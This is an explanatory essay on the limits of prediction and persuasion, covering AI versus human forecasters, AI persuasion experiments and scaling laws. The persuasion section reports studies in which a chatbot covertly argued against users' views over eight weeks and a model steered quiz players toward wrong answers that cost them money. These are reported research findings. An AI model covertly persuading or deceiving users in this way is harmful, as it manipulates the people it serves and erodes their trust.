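In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. These models also had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors, although the study covered only one five-day period.

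Error growth inside an AI model is therefore a poor guide to the real limit, because the model may be easier to predict than the atmosphere. But physics models have faults too, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues think scientists need to revisit the theory of predictability. Two weeks remains the best-supported estimate of the limit for forecasts made in advance, but it is less secure than it was in 2019.

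### What low scores can show

Research on life outcomes has no equivalent of the physics behind the two-week estimate, so claims about limits depend much more on how well people have managed to predict. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue that low scores reveal a limit only if researchers have tried a wide enough range of methods, on enough data, for the best one to perform nearly as well as any method could. The low scores must also not be due to missing facts or a poor choice of what to predict.

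The Fragile Families Challenge tested many methods, with 160 submissions, but its data covered only 4,242 families, described by nearly 13,000 variables. The data also lacked important facts. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not asked about. Other errors came from answers that were too coarse or wrongly recorded. Some came from events after the survey, which no forecaster could have known about at the time.

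The low scores for these children may not generalize to other people or outcomes either. The families were poorer than average, and adolescence is an unsettled time. The best R² in the challenge was 0.23, for whether a family had suffered material hardship. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties in which the R² for hourly wages was 0.53, although total income and employment were still hard to predict.

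They therefore reject the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. In their view, the evidence supports the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

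## Do AI forecasters now beat the best human forecasters?

Human and AI election forecasters can both look up almost anything, unlike the models in the Fragile Families Challenge. A forecasting contest between people and language models therefore tests which side makes better use of nearly the same information.

By December 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Of the three main tests, they finished just behind a team of professionals in one, matched superforecasters' scores from 2024 in another, and won an open competition in the third. All of these margins are small enough to be due to chance.

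### How an AI forecaster works

Metaculus runs dozens of simple AI forecasters, or bots, to compare the language models inside them. According to Metaculus, each bot searches the internet for news about the question and passes the results to a language model with a prompt of about 30 lines. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a yes or a no. Metaculus also asks it to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The bot runs the model five times and submits a combination of the five probabilities.

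Most of the strongest systems have a more elaborate scaffold, the program around the model. Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a budget by March. Cassi AI's system would first generate sub-questions, such as how often past budgets passed on time and whether the government has a majority. It would then search for answers, discard old or irrelevant results, collect forecasts from several language models and have another model analyse their reasoning. If a prediction market's price for the same question differed greatly from the forecast, a model would review the forecast. That last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. On the same test, xAI did equally well with a much simpler scaffold. Its model, Grok, searched the web and made eight forecasts, which the company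 averaged.

A bot can also read more sources than a person would. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

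Scaffolds matter more than they used to. In mid-2025 the best of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96 in its bot tournament, but in spring 2026 the best one came 18th out of 173. By autumn, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated that plain models were about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

More computing power also helped. Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned more before answering scored higher in all eight cases. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that extra computing power should add little to forecasting. But these bots were less accurate than the Pros, so the result shows only that more reasoning helps below the human level.

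### Ten Pros against ten bots

In FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, a team of ten Pro Forecasters competes with a team of ten bots. In spring 2026 the bots faced 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus picked 99 of them at random for the Pros to answer, and compared the teams on those. It chose the ten bots by their scores on the other questions, so that no bot could get onto the team through luck on the 99 used for the comparison.

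The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, without seeing what the Pros had said. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

When an event happens, the head-to-head score is:

100 × ln(bot probability ÷ Pro probability)

When the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probability each team gave to it not happening. Negative scores favour the Pros. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 75%. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −22. If it doesn't, the score is 100 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = +47. If 75% is the true chance, the bots get the negative score three times in four, and their expected score is 0.75 × (−22.3) + 0.25 × 47.0 = −5.

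| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 41% instead of 50%. A score of −0.26 means the bots' probability was typically about 0.3% lower.

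The scores showed no clear trend in the first year, and the bots' true level could have been around −15 throughout. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be luck. The series has no score for autumn 2025, so we can't tell whether the bots improved suddenly or gradually. After the spring season, Wilson (2026) concluded in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the human forecasters were still slightly ahead.

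For the summer season, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they were equally good. With such a small average gap, that p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which gives the interval in the last row. Either team could therefore truly be ahead by as much as in the example where the bots said 60% and the right answer was 75%.

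Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. These rankings slightly understate the bots' performance, because they count total points and some bots missed questions. One of Preseen's bots answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions and finished 15th, although its average score was the fifth highest among the top 20.

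Combining bots helped only up to a point. According to Metaculus, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no (−2.5) and multiple-choice (−5.0) questions and ahead on numerical ones (+3.5). There were only 9 multiple-choice and 27 numerical questions, so these differences may not hold up with more questions. They do fit the impression in Astral Codex Ten that bots are slightly better at finance and people slightly better at everything else.

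### A contest with superforecasters from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute regards market questions as a better test of human-like skill because they often need judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of numbers.

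In late 2025, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 on the Brier score. The best AI score had improved by 0.015 in a year, from 0.117 to 0.102. At that rate, AI systems would catch up in a little over a year. Bastani and colleagues estimated that this would happen in November 2026, with a plausible range from January 2026 to November 2027.

AI forecasters caught up a few months early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, the highest-ranked, and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the evidence that those had caught up was weaker. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system now also ranked above them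 on market questions.

Eight days later, Good Judgment published a response. *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores date from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their normal method. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute's own caveats support part of the objection. The institute says that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

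The extrapolation is necessary because the superforecasters and the latest AI systems have not answered any of the same questions. On market questions, ForecastBench handles this by comparing each forecaster with the market price. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), reports that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, with a Brier score of 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003. It also reports that Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on a different, more recent set of questions.

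The two leads differ by only 0.0047, and comparing them is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. Prediction markets have attracted far more money since 2024, which may have made their prices more accurate. If so, the comparison understates how good Cassi's system is. But a team of superforecasters might also score better in 2026 than in 2024.

Early results on ForecastBench can also be misleading. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. That leaderboard covers only dataset questions. By July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on it, so the March result was premature but reflected a real trend.

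The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would provide a new human score to compare AI with. No results from it seem to be public yet.

### Can anyone beat the market price?

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, so an entrant could get a respectable score by copying it. The price is a strong baseline because it combines the opinions of many people with money at stake. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, in which crowd and market forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were consistently biased on some important subjects.

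Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, even if none of the 527 had a real advantage over the market, about 13 would look significantly better at the usual threshold by luck.

Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came close. Dominus argues that these two need no correction, because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it topped the leaderboard, which can happen partly through luck.

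The comparison was also a little unfair to the entrants, because it used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price they were given was ten days older. On questions where both prices are known, the later one was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. An entrant that didn't look up the current price could therefore have improved on the price it was given and still lost to the later one.

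About half of the questions had a market price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for any forecaster to improve on the market. If the price is 97% and the true chance is 99%, a perfect forecaster would beat the market's Brier score by only 0.02² = 0.0004 on average.

Plain models depend heavily on the market price. ForecastBench's own models, which lack the outside entrants' tools, answered the same questions with and without the price. On an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models had almost no useful information about the questions beyond the price, and their changes to it made their forecasts worse.

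Good Judgment argues that the leading systems may also do little more than follow the market. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on it. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a cut when the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The cut came, but an overconfident forecaster would also have looked good on that decision.

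Partway through the 2026 football World Cup, The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) reported that AI systems were ahead of a crowd of fans but behind the bookmakers.

### The first AI to win the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The seasonal competition is open to people and bots, and other bots came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winner, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, so a bot evidently doesn't need an expensive scaffold to win.

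Luck plays a large part in a competition with only about fifty questions. In the previous Cup, in spring, people took the top two places and a Preseen bot came third. Midway through the summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, according to Astral Codex Ten. One of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

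The result also depends on how many good bots enter. Suppose there are 50 serious competitors, all equally skilled. If 10 of them were bots, bots would take three or more of the top five places about 5% of the time. If 20 were bots, this would happen about 31% of the time. Taking three of the top five places would therefore be good evidence that bots were better if 10 had entered, but not if 20 had.

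Bots look better when the comparison includes casual entrants. In the spring Cup, a simple Metaculus bot came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But it was also 33rd among the 54 competitors who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group, according to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*.

The human competitors may not be the world's best, since they share only $5,000 in prizes. The scoring also rewards staying closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a program that can update every forecast each morning. In Telling the Future, de Neufville calls placings like these "exhibition results" and doesn't treat them as proof that bots have caught up with human forecasters. FutureEval is better evidence because Metaculus picks the Pros and both teams answer the same questions at nearly the same time.

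### Making money from small advantages

Some bots have made a lot of money. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Hindustan Times describes this as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch has gained about 6% on $100,000 since June.

These profits and the finding that no ForecastBench entrant clearly beats the market can both be true, because entrants have to forecast every question, while traders can choose to bet only where they think the price is wrong. Traders can also turn a small advantage into large profits by betting often. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and a bot correctly puts the chance of a payout at 55%. Its expected Brier score is only 0.05² = 0.0025 better than the market's. If it stakes a tenth of its money on each such bet, its fund typically grows by about 0.5% per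 bet. At that rate, turning $35 into $1.94 million would take about 2,200 bets, or ten a day for seven months, ignoring fees and the effect of large bets on prices.

A person might need hours to find and research each of these bets, so speed may explain much of the profit. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat his profits, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and similar bots were now competing for the rest. We also hear more about traders who made millions than about those whose bots lost money.

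AI trading could make the market price a less useful measure of human judgement. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If he is right, a new AI that only matched the market would be matching other AIs and might still be far more accurate than any person.

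Even without being more accurate than the best humans, AI makes good forecasts much easier to get. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch produces one in about ten minutes for a few dollars. Charities and small towns that can't afford superforecasters can afford an AI forecast.

### Have both reached the limit?

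The near-ties of spring and summer 2026 could mean that AI is levelling off at a limit human forecasters had already nearly reached, or that it is still improving and will overtake them.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than people at about 70%. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models on sports matches, and 6% less on films' box-office takings. Reeves suggests that the simple models may already have captured nearly everything that anyone could predict.

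Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, markets beat guessing by about 0.04 on the Brier score. On Metaculus questions, which are largely about world events, the Pros beat guessing by 0.13. This larger margin is a good reason not to apply the sports result to politics, but it is weak evidence of how much better than the Pros anyone could do.

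His estimates of the limit have a similar weakness. On a Metaculus scale where GPT-4 scores 0 and Pros about 35, he gets limits of 56 and 65 by assuming that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on its predecessor, such as prediction markets on simple models. But he and Reeves disagree about whether another improvement of that size is possible.

The two views lead to different predictions. In July, Astral Codex Ten put the best bots at about 31 on that scale, five points behind the Pros, and said that bots were gaining 0.9 points a month. If that continues, they will be at about 42 by July 2027, well above the Pros. If there is a ceiling near the human level, they will level off at 36 or slightly higher. In February 2026, Metaculus projected slower progress, with AI passing the Pros in mid-2027. That projection was based on the major models, which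 Metaculus (2026) ran with a standard prompt, rather than on specialized bots.

In FutureEval, continued progress should soon give the bots a positive score, but a small lead will be hard to detect. If the bots correctly gave events a 75% chance and the Pros gave them 66%, the bots' expected lead would be about 2 points per question. If scores varied as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 640 shared questions, more than six seasons' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting that lead. A lead of 10 points would probably show up within one season.

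The spring results also suggest that at least one of the two teams was making avoidable errors and had not reached the ceiling on accuracy, unless the teams had different information. Two forecasters who make the best possible use of the same information will give the same probability, so their head-to-head score would be zero on every question. The confidence interval for spring implies that scores on individual questions typically varied by about 18 points, which is what you would get for an event with a 75% chance if one team said 71% and the other 79%.

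Averaging two forecasts that are 8 percentage points apart improves the Brier score by 0.04² = 0.0016 compared with the average of their separate scores, so a gap of that size doesn't mean there is a lot left to gain. But both teams could share a much larger error, which would not show up in their disagreement.

De Neufville concludes in Telling the Future that bots are not close to their own ceiling, because they still can't read some web pages that people can, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. If bots can match the best human teams despite these faults, fixing the faults ought to put the bots ahead. How far ahead depends on how much the faults reduce their accuracy, which nobody seems to have measured.

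AI might also stop near the human level for reasons other than chance. Bots mostly learn about current events from news that people write and prices that people set, so they may be missing the same facts as human forecasters. Mantic already gives its AI specialized datasets from behind paywalls, according to Hindustan Times. If those datasets put its bots well ahead, the reason might be better information rather than better judgement.

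No test has shown AI meaningfully outperforming a trained human team, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about election forecasting holds so far. But the same tests give little support to their explanation, that people are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

### Forecasts over years

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within a few months. Governments and companies often need forecasts several years ahead, and good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to have a record on those. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage on these longer forecasts. He may be right, but people also have few scored forecasts that far ahead.

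Researchers can't easily test an AI's forecasting on past events, because a model trained on text about the last ten years was trained on the outcomes too. They would have to remove all information about recent events from the model before asking it to forecast them, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the dream version of the experiment.

AI systems are also weak at forecasting the effects of decisions. A minister may want to know how a tax cut would affect employment, rather than whether employment will rise. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute now expect gradual improvement but still think the best superforecasters are ahead.

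Working out cause and effect is even harder. Voters might elect the opposition because the economy is already getting worse, so a forecast that a bad economy will follow an opposition victory can be accurate even if the opposition does no harm. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what happens, which is impossible in the real world.

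Both people and machines have struggled to predict progress in AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI did. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly for what is new. That works well for elections, but it can fail badly when the rate of change is itself increasing. The blog also reports that some experts see no special problem, because the missed forecasts all concerned the same run of rapid progress and may amount to one large mistake. On that view, forecasters' record on AI could look much better after a few ordinary years.

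## Can AI persuade people better than people can?

The best AI systems and the best people were about equally good at forecasting in 2026. AI is clearly better than people at persuasion, at least in text conversations about policies and small donations. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and there is hardly any evidence on that.

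Persuasion experiments measure success by how much people's beliefs or actions change. Researchers ask people for their views, randomly assign them to different conversations, and then ask again. They don't have to wait for an election to get results, and with about 1,000 conversations per group they can detect a difference of 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale.

Persuasion tests have no perfect score, because nobody knows how far the best possible argument could move people. A tie between AI and people would therefore show little about how close either is to the limit. A clear win for AI would be more informative, because it would show that people are well short of the limit.

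### Debating champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

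The experts had a financial incentive to do well. The best in each group won up to £1,000, and the debaters also earned more per conversation the closer their results came to the AI's. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Persuader | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
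| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| High scorers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 points |

The debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

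Across the first two experiments, even the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Over a typical conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

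Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the AI to the debaters' speed and message length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

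Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were wrong.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. According to the researchers, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12. People seem either to persuade more with each claim or to persuade in other ways too.

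Other experiments disagree about how much facts matter. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that argues people out of conspiracy theories. Roughly halving the length of its messages didn't detectably weaken the effect, but forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments did. However, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling GPT-5 to argue using facts and evidence cut its effect on support for a policy from 20 percentage points to 11. The same instruction seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive. They also found no link between how far a person's view moved and how heavily the conversation relied on sources and numbers, though an AI may use more statistics when someone resists, which could hide an effect.

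Narayanan and Kapoor use persuasion as an example of a task where, unlike in chess, speed gives no decisive advantage. That example is weaker if speed is the main reason for the AI's lead.

They could reply that slow typing is a minor limitation, like the limited patience they were already unsure whether to count, and that simple tools would fix it. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A team of debaters with a file of prepared paragraphs might have done much better. The prediction allows for teams with simple tools, so the experiment doesn't fully test it.

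### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a policy in a survey without spending any money, so for their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain. It came partly from persuading more people to give and partly from larger gifts. However, the canvassers worked by text, and the result might be different on a doorstep.

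AI can also get people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to an AI about a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. They counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The experiments did not compare the AI with human persuaders.

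The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got people to act. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signing it. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. Opinions moved most among people who had not supported the cause. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so a good part of the effect on behaviour was getting people to do something they were already inclined to do.

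### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

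Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The gap was smaller on a finer measure of attitudes, where the conversation's effect was about eleven times as large (0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034).

The most likely reason is limited exposure, since the covert chatbot could argue only when the user gave it an opening. Secrecy probably made little difference. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably change how well it worked. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Their result doesn't show that people persuade better, since no human persuader took part, although a friend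 with the same eight weeks could raise the subject without waiting for an opening.

Campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections also struggled to get people's attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one that used AI chatbots to text voters and got a reply from 1.7% of them. Even if every reply had led to a 13-point shift, the average shift among all the voters it texted would have been about 0.2 points (0.017 × 13).

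Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because too many other things affect an election and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from having a conversation with an AI.

The effects of a conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

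### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor based their prediction on the idea that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anything could be. These experiments refute that idea on the tasks tested so far, at least for individuals working by text. The prediction itself is harder to judge because the experiments involved such small requests.

| What the AI asked for | Cost to the person | AI's effect | Trained people's effect |
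|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy | Nothing | About 13 points | 6.9 to 9.7 points |
| A signature on a petition | Name and email address | 12.8 and 19.7 points | Not tested |
| A donation | Up to £1 | 21.3 pence | 6.6 pence |
| A serious sacrifice | Savings, safety or a job | Not tested | Not tested |

Narayanan and Kapoor would be consistent if they dismissed the donation result. They had already discounted a £20 donation in their 2025 essay, and a £1 donation is even weaker evidence.

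The closest thing to a direct test is a quiz in which persuaders tried to steer players towards wrong answers, which cost the players money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, did this better than people who were paid to succeed. But those people were ordinary online workers, not trained persuaders, and the players lost money because they were misled about a fact, not because they knowingly gave it up. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). Talking someone out of their savings would usually take manipulation, so the best people to compare an AI with might be fraudsters rather than debaters.

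The existing results don't clearly show whether AI would do better or worse in such cases. The petition experiments give some reason to expect AI to do worse when it asks for a real sacrifice, because in them AI mostly mobilized people who already agreed. But AI's advantage over canvassers was greater for donations (about three times the canvassers' effect) than for opinions (just under twice). Ethics rules will probably keep researchers from raising the stakes very far.

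### Do larger models persuade better?

If AI were approaching a limit on persuasion, larger models might bring smaller and smaller gains. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models, the largest trained with more than 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. On average, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points of persuasion. At that rate, each extra point takes about 4.3 times as much computing power as the one before (10 to the power of 1/1.59).

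The trend was clear among models that the researchers had tuned for conversation in the same way, at 1.8 points per tenfold increase. Among models tuned by their own developers, which included the largest, it was only 0.3 points, with a plausible range of −1.2 to 1.9. The trend might be levelling off, but the developers also tuned their models in different ways, which could hide an effect of size.

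Tuning matters. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points, more than the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o.

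Comparisons between generations of models are less clear. Chen and colleagues tested four models in August 2025 and four in November. On the minimum wage, GPT's effect rose from 11.7 points to 14.5 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Claude's rose slightly and Gemini's fell slightly. Grok 4's effect fell from 12.7 to 10.7, even though it was the same model both times. In the second experiment, the models argued for a higher minimum wage as well as against it, so changes of this size may have causes other than the models.

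Over a longer period, AI has plainly improved relative to people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which Tadepalli summarizes, reviewed seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that AI was about as persuasive as people on average. It found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, though it had only a few results for each. Some of the later improvement may come from using conversations, because some earlier studies used single written messages. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message written by the same model.

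The same researchers estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training available in 2025 would shift opinions by 15.9 points. The newer models that beat the debaters shifted them by about 13. However, the newer models had only a persuasive prompt and no special training, and the two sets of experiments used different policies, so the lower figure may not mean that persuasion is levelling off. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that some theories of communication imply a hard psychological limit on how far anyone can be persuaded. They thought a more important obstacle might be that few people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot.

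## Does more computing power buy less and less capability?

In the 2025 persuasion experiments, each tenfold increase in computing power made a model more persuasive by about the same amount. Many other AI abilities have followed the same pattern, so each equal gain has required a larger increase in computing power than the last. The claim that progress is slowing rests mainly on this pattern.

### The arithmetic of a scaling law

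Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score their predictions, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 5% gives 3.0. The model's loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text, and lower is better.

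A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the computing power, data or model size used in training. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published this one for computing power:

loss = k ÷ C^0.05

Here C is computing power and k is a constant. Multiplying computing power by ten divides the loss by 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power.

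| Computing power | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | |
| 1,000 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 million | 3.01 | 1.24 |
| 1 billion | 2.13 | 0.88 |

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used this formula to argue that scaling has diminishing returns. If we define accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, the computing power needed rises as the 20th power of the accuracy, the data as the 11th and the model's size as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow that fast. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. According to the formula, each step cut the loss by only 19%.

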